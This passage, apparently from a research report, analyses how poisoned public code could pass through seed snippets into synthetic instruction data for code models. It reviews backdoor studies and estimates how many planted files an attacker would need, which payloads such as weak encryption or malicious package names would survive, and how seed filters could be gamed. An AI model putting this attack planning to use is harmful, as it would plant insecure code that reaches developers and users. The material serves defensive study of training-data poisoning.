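Here φ(t) is the embedding of a token *t*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Adding *d* to the trigger word's embedding gives the payload word's embedding. In each poisoned file, the attacker replaces the trigger word with a random token *t* and the payload word with *M(t)*. The model is trained on many such pairs but never on the real trigger and payload together. In principle, this works for any trigger and any payload, but the pattern is harder to learn, and the attack did worse at a 1% poisoning rate than at 2%.

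The attacker again needs to control only data, and to know enough about the target's code to choose a trigger. In a variant called prompt indexing, the trigger determines which words of the prompt the model assembles into a payload. This variant also requires the attacker to be able to edit the victim's repository.

Rubel and colleagues also retested the TrojanPuzzle approach, with the payload in live code and a licence or copyright notice as the trigger. They used the same 350-million-parameter model and counted a prompt as a success if any of ten suggestions was insecure. The results were uneven:

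| Weakness and poisoning rate | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, clean training | 18% | 15% |
| Path traversal, 0.2% | 36% | 35% |
| Path traversal, 1% | 17% | 83% |
| Weak password hashing, 0.2% | 3% | 69% |
| Weak password hashing, 1% | 0% | 90% |
| SQL injection, clean training | 17% | 19% |
| SQL injection, 0.2% | 42% | 35% |
| SQL injection, 1% | 28% | 25% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the path traversal poison roughly doubled the rate of insecure suggestions, but the trigger made no difference. The model seems to have learned to suggest insecure code before it learned to do so only when the trigger was present. The SQL injection trigger did not work at any poisoning rate, including 2%.

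Results on larger models were also mixed. At a 2% poisoning rate, the path traversal attack succeeded on 93% of prompts with a 6-billion-parameter model, but the password attack's success rate fell from 91% on the smallest model to 33%. Rubel and colleagues suspect the password attack weakened because larger models treat numbers as whole units, which interferes with a payload built from part of a year. Reaching the 2% rate required 8,400 poisoned samples, made up of 210 copies of each of 40 base files.

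### When the attacker also controls training

The highest success rates on a large recent model come from an attack that an attacker could not carry out by planting files. In *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisons an open model through training and publishes it as a helpful coding assistant. The trigger is the formatting of the victim's code, such as the line breaks and spacing that an automatic formatter produces. Programmers who use that formatter activate the backdoor without typing anything unusual.

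Tran and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages, first to recognise formatting styles and then to write insecure code in response to one of them. When the flaw was a failure to check user input, the model wrote vulnerable code for 94.9% of prompts with the trigger and 3.2% of those without it. On real-world scripts with SQL queries, the rate with the trigger was only 35.3%. Someone who only publishes files can't set the order of training or poison half of the second-stage data, so these figures are weak evidence about planted snippets.

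In the first of two more relevant side experiments, Tran and colleagues mixed all the data into a single training run on a smaller model, and no backdoor formed. They attribute this to the large share of harmless examples. Yet for the input-checking weakness, about 8% of the examples were poisoned, far more than in the successful attacks on CodeGen. The trained model's results were also almost identical to the original's, which suggests that the run barely changed the model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that mixing in clean data prevents a backdoor.

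In the second side experiment, Tran and colleagues used existing vulnerable code instead of crafted poison. They scanned 6 million scripts from The Stack, the corpus that supplied Magicoder's seeds, and trained the 32-billion-parameter model to reproduce the vulnerable functions they found. Vulnerable completions rose from 3.4% to 38.2% for input checking, from 3.5% to 14.2% for path traversal and from 0.5% to 2.3% for cross-site scripting. The team concludes that public code makes poor poison because its quality is low and its purposes vary too much. But the elevenfold increase for input checking is a strong result for an attacker who doesn't need a trigger, though it is close to a worst case because every training example was flawed.

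### From a poisoned training file to a poisoned seed

None of these experiments passes the poison through a teacher, so they are only indirect evidence about seed snippets. A completion model can learn from a whole planted file, but a teacher sees at most 15 lines of it, and the student sees only what the teacher writes.

A short snippet seldom contains both a trigger and its payload if they are far apart, though the odds depend on how the developer cuts it. TrojanPuzzle relies on an import line near the top of the file and a call further down. Rubel and colleagues placed the trigger up to 150 lines before the payload. A snippet with only the payload gives the teacher an insecure call with nothing to link it to the trigger, and one with only the trigger gives it a harmless import line or licence notice.

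Rewriting is a bigger obstacle for TrojanPuzzle. Its pattern exists only across many copies, each of which must have the same random word in two exact places. A teacher that writes each example afresh will probably replace the meaningless word with a sensible one or correct the import line. Either change would break the pattern. Because Magicoder took only one snippet from each file, a 0.2% poisoning rate would also require poisoned pairs from about 150 planted files.

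| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the training text must contain | Likely outcome with a seed (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, all projects | Data only; also tested with control of training | A single line with a weak option | Fits in the snippet, and the teacher may keep it |
| Schuster and colleagues, one project | Data only; also tested with control of training | A weak option near text that identifies the project | The teacher probably drops the identifying text |
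| SIMPLE | Data only | An insecure call in a suitable file | The call may survive, with less of its context |
| COVERT | Data only | The same, inside a docstring | If the teacher copies the call into live code, static analysis can find it |
| TrojanPuzzle | Data only | Matching random words across many copies | The pattern breaks |
| CodeBreaker | Data only | A disguised insecure call, with a trigger in the backdoor version | The teacher may simplify the disguise, leaving secure or openly insecure code |
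| Rubel and colleagues | Data only; prompt indexing also needs edits to the victim's repository | Related words up to 150 lines apart | The pattern breaks |
| *Poison with Style* | Data and training | Consistent formatting, taught in stages | Not possible by publishing files alone |

Plain insecure habits, such as ECB or a low number of rounds, suit the seed route better. They fit on one line and need no trigger. They are also valid code that many programmers write, so a teacher asked only for correct solutions has no obvious reason to change them. The results for path traversal at 0.2% and for the vulnerable code in The Stack both suggest that models can pick up such habits without a carefully built backdoor.

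In exchange, the attacker loses the concealment of a backdoor and may add little to the mistakes the model has already learned from careless programmers. Yan and colleagues found that even their clean models often wrote programs that accept connections on every available network interface, a recognised weakness. Rarer mistakes would give the attacker more but are harder to teach than common ones.

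In one respect, a teacher could make the poison stronger than it was in the original file. Tran and colleagues attribute the weak effect of public code to its low quality and lack of focus, and a teacher corrects both by turning a fragment into a clear request with a complete solution. If the flaw survives the rewriting, the student is trained on it as the right answer to the kind of question that users ask.

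## The case that generating new tasks blocks the poison

When instruction data is generated from seed snippets, the student model is not trained on the planted file itself. An uncompromised teacher model receives a fragment of the file, at most 15 lines in Magicoder's case, and writes a new task and solution. The teacher has already learned from a vast amount of other code how to query a database or hash a password, and it is prompted to take inspiration from the snippet, not to copy it. The attack fails at this point unless the teacher reproduces the flaw anyway.

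Longer pipelines make it harder for planted code to reach the student model. In OpenCodeInstruct, the model that writes the final solutions never receives the public function. On this view, a planted file can usually influence only the topics of a few tasks.

### Poisoned models that produce nearly clean data

The main evidence for this view comes from general text, not code. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, asked whether poison spreads from one model to the next through synthetic data. In their scenario, one developer trains an upstream model on a poisoned corpus. A second developer collects queries from public datasets, users or crowd workers, has the upstream model answer them, and trains a new model on the answers. The attacker can poison the first corpus but cannot control the queries.

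Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. Some of the poison taught the model an opinion about a politician, a false value for the constant *e*, or a preference for one technology company. The rest installed backdoors, such as one that made the model respond negatively whenever a trigger appeared. They then gave each poisoned model new queries from the same datasets and measured the infection rate, the share of answers that contained the payload.

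The poison usually took hold in the upstream model but hardly appeared in the synthetic data. Across five published backdoor methods and three kinds of payload, the attack success rate on the upstream model ranged from 24.5% to 100%, while the infection rate never exceeded 0.45%. Liang and colleagues put the infection rate below 0.1%, but several of their own results are higher. The highest, 1.10% for the false value of *e*, is still only about half the poisoning rate of the original training data.

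They explain the result by what people ask about. In a sample of 4.3 million queries, they looked for those related to the poisoned topics. The shares in four pairings of topic and dataset were 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00%. A model that insults a politician only when asked about that politician will seldom do so while answering general questions. In simplified form:

*infection rate ≈ q × a*

Here *q* is the share of queries that touch the poisoned topic, and *a* is the chance that the model produces the payload in response to such a query. Poisoning more of the upstream corpus can raise *a*, but *a* cannot exceed 1, so the infection rate cannot exceed *q*. If 0.24% of queries touch the topic, at most 24 answers in 10,000 will carry the payload. Liang and colleagues conclude that even a poisoning rate of 40% would not help the attacker, who does not control the queries.

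The argument depends on the payload staying within its topic. But the 1.10% result is more than four times the largest share of related queries, which suggests that some of the poison leaked into answers about other topics.

### A redesigned attack that spreads

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to increase this leakage. They placed the payload inside ordinary answers on unrelated subjects instead of adding the poison as separate examples, and the upstream model learned to produce the payload in response to almost anything. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate on the upstream model, followed by the infection rate, for the backdoor that causes negative responses.

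| Backdoor method | Ordinary attack | Redesigned attack | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.50% / 0.15% | 56.57% / 52.97% | 100.00% / 70.82% |
| CTBA | 100.00% / 0.45% | 18.50% / 61.42% | 100.00% / 67.25% |
| MTBA | 95.50% / 0.30% | 64.00% / 58.10% | 98.00% / 62.25% |
| Sleeper Agent | 24.50% / 0.00% | 50.00% / 65.72% | 72.00% / 61.32% |
| VPI | 98.00% / 0.02% | 52.00% / 63.22% | 99.50% / 60.75% |

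At the same 2% poisoning rate, more than half of the synthetic answers now contained the payload. The redesigned attack usually worked less well on the upstream model, but mixing it with the ordinary attack largely solved this. Liang and colleagues also trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. The ordinary attack faded after the first model, while the redesigned one stayed effective for five generations.

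So synthetic data is not inherently safe. The attacks it blocked had not been designed to pass through it. But the redesigned attack corrupts the model that writes the data, and someone who only plants seed snippets does not do that. Its payloads were also sentences inserted into prose, and Liang and colleagues did not test whether a model could learn to insert insecure code into unrelated programs in the same way.

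### Seed snippets give the attacker some of the queries

The claim that attackers don't control the queries does not hold for seeded generation, because the prompt includes the snippet, and whoever wrote the snippet wrote part of the query. If developers pick a planted passage as a seed, that query will include the poisoned topic, however rarely users ask about it.

The attacker still controls only a small share of the queries. In the formula, *q* becomes the share of seeds that contain a planted passage, and it still limits how much poison can get through. One such seed makes up 0.0013% of the queries in Magicoder's dataset of about 75,000 samples, so the attacker would need about 180 of them to match the 0.24% in the study by Liang and colleagues. The query argument now depends on how likely planted passages are to be selected as seeds, and no longer on their topic. The attacker can therefore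 choose a common topic, such as database access, where more users would later receive the payload.

The other difference favours the defender. The upstream models in the study had been trained to produce the payload, and most did so reliably when the trigger appeared. A clean teacher has had no such training, so *a* depends on how readily it repeats insecure code from its prompt, and could be far below the near-certainty of a successful backdoor. Because the two differences have opposite effects, the infection rates that Liang and colleagues measured are not estimates of what would happen in a seeded dataset.

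The argument that generating new tasks blocks the poison therefore depends largely on the teacher being clean. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) shows that students reliably inherited a backdoor from a malicious teacher after very little exposure to the trigger. However, those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which reveal more than finished text does. Someone who plants files on GitHub might also poison the teacher, since code models generally train on public repositories.

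### Rewriting removes odd text better than ordinary content

Two studies of rewriting come closer to what a clean teacher does, because in both a model reads the poisoned text and writes a new version. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this as a defence by having one model rewrite every example in chat data containing five kinds of backdoor, then fine-tuning four other models of up to 8 billion parameters on the result. They did the same with poison that has no trigger, using 5,000 examples of which 2% were malicious. The averages below are the share of triggered prompts that produced the harmful behaviour and, for poison without a trigger, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests.

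| Treatment of the training data | Backdoors | Poison without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| The same, with similar harmless examples in the prompt | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrasing cut the success of backdoors by almost half but did little against poison without a trigger, and nothing for two of the four models. A backdoor needs the trigger and the payload to survive together, whereas a harmful answer can keep its meaning in different words. Adding harmless examples to the rewriter's prompt gave a smaller further gain against backdoors but roughly halved the success of poison without a trigger.

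Graf and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran poisoned web text through synthetic rewriting. The rewriting removed unnatural strings, such as those meant to make a model respond with nonsense. But about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs remained, because they read like normal content.

An outdated encryption setting also reads like normal content, so these results support the earlier inference that simple insecure habits are more likely than backdoors to pass through a teacher. Actual survival rates for seeds are probably lower, because paraphrasing starts from the complete example and aims to preserve its meaning, while an OSS-Instruct teacher is given a fragment and generates something new. On the other hand, an insecure line of code may be harder to recognise as harmful than an answer that helps with a crime.

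### What Magicoder's comparison shows about security

Magicoder also tested training without a teacher model, and the results seem to support the case that generating new tasks blocks the poison. Training directly on pairs of comments and functions did not improve the HumanEval+ score and made the model worse in other programming languages. Training on the generated pairs improved both, raising the average over the other languages from 29.6% to 37.8%.

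The comparison was fairly well matched. About 11,000 of the direct pairs that Wei and colleagues collected overlapped with the seed snippets. The pairs also closely resembled the benchmark problems, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the poor result. Wei and colleagues suspect that the pairs were too noisy, with comments that didn't properly match the code. The teacher, by contrast, turned loosely related fragments into consistent problems and solutions.

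This shows that the data's usefulness comes mainly from the teacher's text. A teacher that repairs mismatched comments might also repair some security flaws, but the experiment doesn't test that. Unlike a mismatched solution, an insecure one can still fully solve the stated problem.

Direct training on the public code left the student's HumanEval+ score unchanged but lowered its scores in the other languages, so the student did not ignore that code. HumanEval+ measures whether short programs work, and a model could pick up an insecure habit without its score changing. The completion models in the previous section learned payloads from raw files without becoming less accurate on other code.

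The examples that Wei and colleagues published also show that a teacher can do more than glance at the seed:

- **One line of shell script.** The teacher wrote a Python task with a similar purpose but did not reuse the line.
- **A few import statements.** The teacher wrote a program to control an electric motor, and the solution imports the same specialised library as the seed.
- **The start of a Java class.** The teacher wrote a whole banking system. The solution repeats the class name and the configuration lines above it.

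The three examples show that names, libraries and settings can pass from the seed to the solution unchanged. In the Java case, the teacher copied configuration, which is where many security choices are made. But the examples were chosen, so they can't show how often this happens, and none of the seeds was insecure. If the seeds' content is part of why the method works, as Wei and colleagues suggest, developers can't tell the teacher to ignore it without losing that benefit.

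### Reducing the seed to a list of concepts

A later pipeline puts a real barrier between the seed and the task. Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, include several members of the Magicoder team. They wanted to tune a code model without a stronger teacher, so the same model writes the data and then trains on it. The process has four steps:

1. The model reads a documented Python function from The Stack and lists the programming concepts in it, such as "pattern matching" or "data type conversion".
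2. It writes a new task from those concepts, along with a randomly chosen difficulty and type of program.
3. It writes several solutions to the task, each with its own tests.
4. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs the tests. The pipeline discards solutions that fail and picks one of the passing solutions at random.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the first step removes. The seed function is supposed to return the domain of an email address, but it also puts "www." in front. The model reduced the function to the concepts of domain extraction, URL manipulation and string manipulation. The resulting task is to write a class that processes emails and web addresses. Its solution extracts the domain without adding "www.", because none of the concepts described that prefix.

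A planted flaw could disappear in the same way. "Password hashing" does not record how many rounds the original function used, and "database query" does not record whether it handled user input safely. An odd word or unusual import used as a trigger would be even less likely to appear on the list. But a concept can name the weak option. If the list includes "ECB encryption", the task may require it, and a correct solution would then have to be insecure. The concept step therefore protects well against flaws in the details of the code, but much less well against insecure choices that have a name.

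Developers have reasons unrelated to security to adopt the step. The tuned model scored 65.2% on HumanEval+ when tasks were generated using concepts, compared with 59.8% when the model wrote tasks directly from the same kind of seed. Even with random snippets as seeds, using concepts gave a score of 64.0%. Wei and colleagues think that raw code in the prompt distracts the model and makes the tasks less natural.

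The tests help quality as well. Training only on passing solutions gave 65.2%, random solutions gave 61.6%, and failing ones gave 57.9%. The tests do less for security than the concept step does. They check whether a program performs its task, and the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests. In the email example, the generated class has a method that opens a web address in the user's browser, and the tests don't cover that method. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some generated tests may be wrong, and even correct ones would miss flaws that don't affect normal use. The filters on the seed functions check types, documentation and duplicates, but not security.

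When one model does everything, a flaw it learned in pretraining can also enter the data through its own solutions, without help from the seed. If planted files had reached that pretraining, the model would be like the poisoned upstream model that Liang and colleagues studied, except that planted seeds could also supply concepts that steer tasks towards the poisoned topic. That would raise *q*, whose low value kept infection low in their experiments. The attacker's files would have to both poison the model in pretraining and be selected as seeds, and neither study tested this combination.

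## How likely a planted file is to be chosen as a seed

A planted file can affect a dataset like Magicoder's only if the developer samples the file and extracts a snippet that includes the planted passage. Published counts are enough to estimate both probabilities.

### The odds for a single file

Suppose a developer takes *n* seeds from a corpus of *N* files, at most one per file, and the corpus contains *k* planted files. (Here *n* counts seeds, not the attacker's files as in the seven-link chain, and *k* counts only planted files that have survived collection and cleaning.) If every file has the same chance, three results follow:

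- Each planted file becomes a seed with probability *n/N*.
- The expected number of planted seeds is *kn/N*.
- The chance of at least one planted seed is *1 − (1 − n/N)^k*.

The last formula multiplies the probabilities of missing each planted file and subtracts the product from 1. This assumes that the draws are independent, which is not exactly true when a developer never takes the same file twice, but the error is negligible in a corpus of millions of files.

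Magicoder's seeds came from the training data of StarCoder, a code model from the research collaboration BigCode. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) report in *StarCoder* that this data contained 12,866,649 Python files after filtering and the removal of near-duplicates. Wei and colleagues took 40,000 Python seeds, so each file had about a 1 in 322 chance of being chosen.

An attacker with 100 planted Python files could therefore expect 0.31 seeds, and would have a 27% chance of getting at least one. With 1,000 files, the expected number is 3.1 and the chance of at least one is 96%. The chance passes 50% at 223 files.

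### Differences between languages

The same calculation works for the other languages, for which Wei and colleagues took 5,000 seeds each.

| Language | Files in the corpus | Seeds | Odds for one file | At least one seed from 100 planted files | From 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 1,380,468 | 5,000 | 1 in 276 | 30% | 97% |
| Python | 12,866,649 | 40,000 | 1 in 322 | 27% | 96% |
| Shell | 2,206,327 | 5,000 | 1 in 441 | 20% | 90% |
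| C++ | 6,353,527 | 5,000 | 1 in 1,271 | 8% | 54% |
| TypeScript | 10,547,331 | 5,000 | 1 in 2,109 | 5% | 38% |
| C# | 10,801,285 | 5,000 | 1 in 2,160 | 5% | 37% |
| PHP | 15,683,017 | 5,000 | 1 in 3,137 | 3% | 27% |
| Java | 20,071,773 | 5,000 | 1 in 4,014 | 2% | 22% |

The table omits Swift. Magicoder's list of seeds includes 5,000 in Swift, but Li and colleagues left that language out of their training data by mistake and give no file count for it.

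A Rust file was nearly 15 times as likely to become a seed as a Java file, because Wei and colleagues took the same number of seeds from a much smaller pool. Equal quotas give the student a useful variety of languages, but they also make a planted file more likely to be chosen if it is in a language with fewer files. If Wei and colleagues had divided the 35,000 non-Python seeds in the table in proportion to the number of files, every file in those seven languages would have had a 1 in 1,916 chance of being chosen.

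One planted seed also makes up a larger share of a small quota. It would be 0.02% of the Rust seeds but only 0.0025% of the Python seeds. This matters if the student learns behavior separately for each language, though the teacher does not always write in the seed's language. Wei and colleagues count about 43,000 Python samples in the finished dataset, but only 40,000 seeds were in Python, so at least roughly 3,000 of those samples came from seeds in other languages.

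All the odds in the table are slightly too high for the finished dataset, because cleaning removed about one generated sample in sixteen.

### If the draw is not uniform

The calculation assumes that Wei and colleagues drew files uniformly at random, but the Magicoder paper doesn't explain how they picked them.

In their developer notes, Wei and colleagues describe a script that starts at a chosen position in the raw data and stops after producing a set number of samples. The example run covers only Python, which fits the layout of BigCode's *StarCoder Training Dataset*, where each language has its own directory. The script may therefore have read a continuous stretch of files instead of picking them from across the corpus.

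If the corpus is in random order, a continuous stretch is equivalent to a random sample. If files from the same repository are next to each other, the expected number of planted seeds is the same, but they tend to be chosen together. In an extreme case, 100 planted Python files are side by side and the developer reads 40,000 consecutive files from a random starting point. The expected number of planted seeds is still 0.31, but the chance of getting at least one falls from 27% to 0.3%, because a stretch that includes any of the planted files usually includes all 100.

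Bunching is bad for an attacker who needs only one seed. It could suit an attack that needs many poisoned pairs in the same dataset, because a success, though rare, would put many planted files among the seeds. A developer can prevent bunching by shuffling the corpus before choosing seeds, or by limiting how many seeds come from one repository or owner.

### Whether the snippet includes the planted passage

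Most snippets from a planted file would contain none of the attack. Wei and colleagues don't give the probability of each snippet length, so this estimate assumes that all lengths from 1 to 15 lines are equally likely and that the snippet has to fit inside the file.

Take a file of 100 lines with a planted passage of 3 lines, well away from either end. A snippet of *L* lines can start in *101 − L* places. It contains the whole passage from *L − 2* of those places, provided that *L* is at least 3. The chance for a given length is therefore *(L − 2) / (101 − L)*, which rises from 1/98 for a 3-line snippet to 13/86, or 15%, for a 15-line one. Lengths of 1 and 2 contribute nothing. Averaging over all 15 lengths gives *w*, the chance that a random snippet contains the complete passage:

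*w = (1/98 + 2/97 + 3/96 + … + 13/86) / 15 ≈ 1.012 / 15 ≈ 6.7%*

If a snippet can instead start on any line and stop early at the end of the file, every denominator becomes 100, and the result is 91 / 1,500, or 6.1%, which is almost the same as under the other reading.

A planted Python file has a 1/322 × 6.7% chance, or about 1 in 4,800, of being selected and yielding a complete passage. An attacker would need about 4,800 planted files to expect one complete passage among Magicoder's seeds. Even then, the chance of getting none is 37%. Raising the chance of at least one to 95% takes about 14,300 files. In Java, an attacker would need about 59,000 files to expect one complete passage.

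The result depends heavily on the length of the passage, again in a 100-line Python file:

| Length of the planted passage | Chance that a snippet contains all of it | Planted files per complete passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 line | 8.8% | 3,600 |
| 3 lines | 6.7% | 4,800 |
| 5 lines | 4.9% | 6,500 |
| 10 lines | 1.6% | 20,000 |
| 15 lines | 0.08% | 415,000 |
| 16 lines or more | 0% | Impossible |

These odds are another reason to expect simple insecure habits rather than backdoors. A seed copies a backdoor completely only if it contains the trigger, the payload and every line between them, so even a ten-line gap makes a complete copy rare.

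The chance also depends on the length of the file. In a 300-line file, the chance for a 3-line passage drops to 2.1%, and the attacker needs about 15,000 files. In a file much shorter than 100 lines, the chance is higher because the snippet covers a larger share of the text, so the attacker could need fewer than the 4,800 files in the example.

A snippet can also contain only part of a planted passage. In the 100-line file, 11% of snippets include at least one of the three planted lines, and 6.7% include all three. A fragment may be enough if a single line contains the insecure choice. In the other 89% of snippets, the teacher receives only ordinary code from the attacker's file.

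### From a few seeds to a poisoning rate

Getting one planted passage into the seeds is much easier than reaching a high poisoning rate. When the draw is uniform, planted files make up the same share of the seeds as of the corpus, on average. The snippet then reduces that share further, since only a fraction *w* of the planted seeds contain the passage:

*share of seeds with a complete passage = (k/N) × w*

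The 0.2% poisoning rate that Aghakhani and colleagues used would mean about 150 poisoned pairs in Magicoder's dataset. Getting 150 complete passages from Python seeds would take about 715,000 planted files, or 5.6% of all the Python files in the corpus, even if the teacher reproduced every payload and cleaning removed none of the resulting pairs. Random selection is therefore a strong defence against an attack that needs this rate, but a much weaker one if a handful of bad examples is enough.

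An attacker who doesn't mind which model is affected has more chances of getting a file chosen, because a planted file stays in the corpus and later developers may draw it too. If ten developers each took an independent sample of Magicoder's size, 100 planted Python files would have a 96% chance of supplying at least one seed, the same as 1,000 files in a single draw. But the seeds would usually end up in different datasets, so they would not add up to a higher poisoning rate in any one dataset.

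### How pipeline design changes the odds

A planted file's odds of being chosen as a seed can differ between Magicoder and other datasets that start from public code. The table compares Magicoder's Python seeds with a hypothetical draw from a larger corpus and with two pipelines that use whole functions.

| Design | Seeds and pool | Odds of selection | What the teacher receives | Final samples per seed |
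|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder, Python | 40,000 from 12.9 million files | 1 in 322 | 1 to 15 lines | At most 1 |
| The same draw from RefineCode | 40,000 from 58.6 million files | 1 in 1,466 | 1 to 15 lines | At most 1 |
| SelfCodeAlign | 248,934 from 5.4 million functions | 1 in 22 on average | The whole function, then only its concepts | About 0.3 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 1.43 million functions, plus competition problems | Every function that passes the filters | The whole function, then only the task | About 3.4 |

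**A larger corpus lowers the odds.** RefineCode, which Huang and colleagues built for OpenCoder, has 58,640,346 Python files after filtering, 4.6 times as many as StarCoder's training data. With 40,000 random seeds and the same 3-line passage, an attacker would need to plant about 22,000 files to expect one complete copy among the seeds. RefineCode has 6.1 million Rust files, so if 5,000 seeds were drawn from them, each file would have a 1 in 1,217 chance of being chosen, compared with 1 in 276 in StarCoder's data.

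This protection grows only if the number of clean files grows faster than the number of planted ones. If both grow at the same rate, planted files make up the same share of the seeds however large the corpus gets.

Using more seeds makes it more likely that a planted file is chosen, and doubling the number of seeds, *n*, doubles the expected number of planted ones. Developers have a reason to use more, because Ahmad and colleagues found that larger seed sets led to better code generation. But the dataset grows along with the number of seeds, so the expected poisoning rate doesn't change. The extra seeds help an attacker only if the effect on the student model depends on the number of bad examples rather than their share of the dataset.

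**A planted file's chance of being chosen also depends on whether developers sample files or whole repositories.** Each row of stack-v3-train, a newer corpus, is a whole repository, according to a dataset card on Hugging Face. If a developer picked rows at random and used one snippet from each, 100 planted files in a single repository would share one chance of selection instead of having 100. A file in a small repository would also be more likely to be chosen than a file in a large one.

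**A scorer makes the odds unequal.** Suppose a scorer like the one Huang and colleagues used for Educational-Instruct accepts the best tenth of a corpus, and the developer takes the same number of seeds as before. A planted file in that tenth is ten times as likely to become a seed, and one outside it has no chance. The average over all files stays the same, but an attacker can improve a planted file's odds by writing code that looks good.

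Huang and colleagues also generated some of the data for the last stage of pretraining from files that contain keywords typical of programming exercises. A keyword filter is an even weaker barrier than a quality score, because a file with the right keywords passes it regardless of what else the file contains.

### An entrance test instead of a lottery

*SelfCodeAlign* goes further and removes chance from the choice of seeds. Wei and colleagues extracted 5,359,051 documented Python functions from The Stack and kept all 248,934 that passed their filters. A function had to meet these conditions:

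- It stands at the top level of its file and has a docstring. Only about 20% of Python functions have one.
- It returns a value, so that tests can check the result.
- It passes a type checker, which also confirms that the code refers only to names that exist.
- It contains no text from the benchmarks.
- A language model judges its documentation to be adequate.
- It is not a near-duplicate of another function that the pipeline has kept.

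About 1 function in 22 passed, but this is an average over all the code that programmers published. An attacker could do better by reading the published conditions and writing functions that meet them. Insecure functions can meet them too, because the conditions only describe tidy code. A function written this way would almost certainly become a seed if it reached the corpus and the model that judges documentation made no mistake.

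The prompt also includes the whole function, rather than a random snippet that might miss the passage. The combined chance could therefore be close to 1, compared with about 1 in 4,800 for a 3-line passage in a Python file under Magicoder's design.

Some seeds produce no training example because the pipeline discards tasks for which no solution passes its tests. Wei and colleagues ended up with 74,000 pairs, or about 0.3 per seed if the full run used every seed. In smaller trials with five models, 37,000 seeds produced between 11,000 and 16,000 pairs, or 0.30 to 0.43 per seed.

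At 0.3 pairs per seed, about 500 planted functions would account for 0.2% of the finished dataset. Magicoder's design would require about 715,000 planted files for the same share. This comparison covers only selection, and most of those 500 functions might influence only the topic because of the concept step. An entrance test without that step would be far more dangerous, because the teacher would write directly from code the attacker had prepared.

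A developer can restore some uncertainty by drawing seeds at random from the functions that pass the filters. Wei and colleagues did this in their smaller trials, though only to save work, and each function had about a 1 in 7 chance of being chosen. Random sampling makes the finished dataset smaller but doesn't change the expected poisoning rate. It protects best when the pool is much larger than the number of seeds, but strict filters shrink the pool.

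### When one seed produces many tasks

Some pipelines generate several samples from each seed, which multiplies the effect of a successful selection. If *m* is the average number of final samples per seed and *t* is the share in which the payload survives, then:

*expected poisoned samples = k × (n/N) × w × m × t*

In Magicoder, *m* is at most 1. In OpenCodeInstruct, about 1.46 million starting tasks led to about 5 million final samples, so *m* is about 3.4.

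The wording of a poisoned task could strongly influence a new task if the model modified the poisoned task alone, but it would be only one of several influences if the model worked from several tasks at once. The figure of 3.4 is therefore the average number of descendants and does not measure how closely they resemble the original.

The pipeline discards the first solutions, so these descendants inherit only the text of the task. But a task that specifies a weak encryption mode by name could lead to several more that specify it, each with a new solution that uses it.

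Generating the same number of samples from every seed raises the number of poisoned samples but not their share, since the number of clean samples grows at the same rate. The share rises only if planted seeds produce more samples that remain in the dataset, on average, than other seeds. That could happen by chance, or because a developer generates more tasks from seeds with high quality scores.

Giving the teacher the same seed several times raises the chance that at least one sample carries the payload. Ahmad and colleagues built their comparison dataset from three runs of plain OSS-Instruct, so the teacher had three chances to copy a flaw from each function. If the teacher passes on the payload with probability *t* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the three samples carries it is *1 − (1 − t)^3*. When *t* is 20%, this chance is 49%.

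## What the teacher model does with a planted snippet

Once a planted passage is in the teacher's prompt, the attack depends on *t*, the chance that the teacher passes on the payload. No one has measured *t* directly, so the evidence has to come from published examples of seeds and their tasks, and from experiments that put insecure code in a model's prompt for other reasons.

### Six seeds and the tasks they produced

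Wei and colleagues published six of Magicoder's seeds, including the shell command, imports and Java class described earlier, with shortened versions of the tasks and solutions the teacher wrote from them.

| Seed | Task | What the solution keeps | What the teacher changes or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell command that runs a script on a dataset | Write a Python program that generates an error file from a dataset | The purpose, and two inputs (a file path and a number) | A new language, and any path instead of one fixed path |
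| Three imports, one of them a library for simulating electric motors | Build a reinforcement-learning agent that controls a motor | The motor library, under the same abbreviation | A specific simulated motor and a learning algorithm |
| The opening lines of a Java class called AxonbankApplication | Build a simple banking application | The class name and the configuration lines above it | Accounts, deposits, withdrawals and imports from the Axon framework |
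| Three statements that turn numbers into colours | Write a function that calculates colours for a set of cutoff values | Two of the statements, including a guard against division by zero | A choice of colour scheme instead of a fixed one |
| The first line of a method called "render" | Complete the method so that it returns a shape as text | The method's name | The surrounding class and everything the method does |
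| The comment "Set degrees" | Write a class that represents a temperature | The idea of setting degrees | Conversion between three temperature scales |

The colour example is the closest to a payload because the teacher exactly copied a small decision about an unusual case, the guard against division by zero. If the seed had lacked the guard, the teacher might have left it out too, or it might have added one anyway.

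The Java example shows that a name in the seed can lead the teacher to add related code that the seed doesn't contain. The visible seed lines contain no import from the Axon framework, a library for building business applications. The teacher probably inferred the import from the names AxonConfig and AxonbankApplication.

The teacher model preserved exact values less well. It replaced the fixed file path and the fixed colour scheme with user-chosen inputs, as a good programmer would when turning a fragment into a general exercise. A payload that depends on an exact value could be lost in the same way.

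### What would probably carry over

The predictions here are inferences from the six examples and the wording of the prompt, not measured results.

Library names are the most likely to survive, because a task built around a library needs that library. An attacker could exploit this by promoting a malicious package, since only its name would have to survive. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes an earlier attack, ImportSnare, which used poisoned documentation to make code generators import packages the attacker controlled.

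Insecure settings and common idioms, such as a database query built by joining strings, are also likely to survive because they are valid code. Web addresses are less certain to survive. A task about a particular online service may need its address, but the teacher could replace it with a placeholder or an input.

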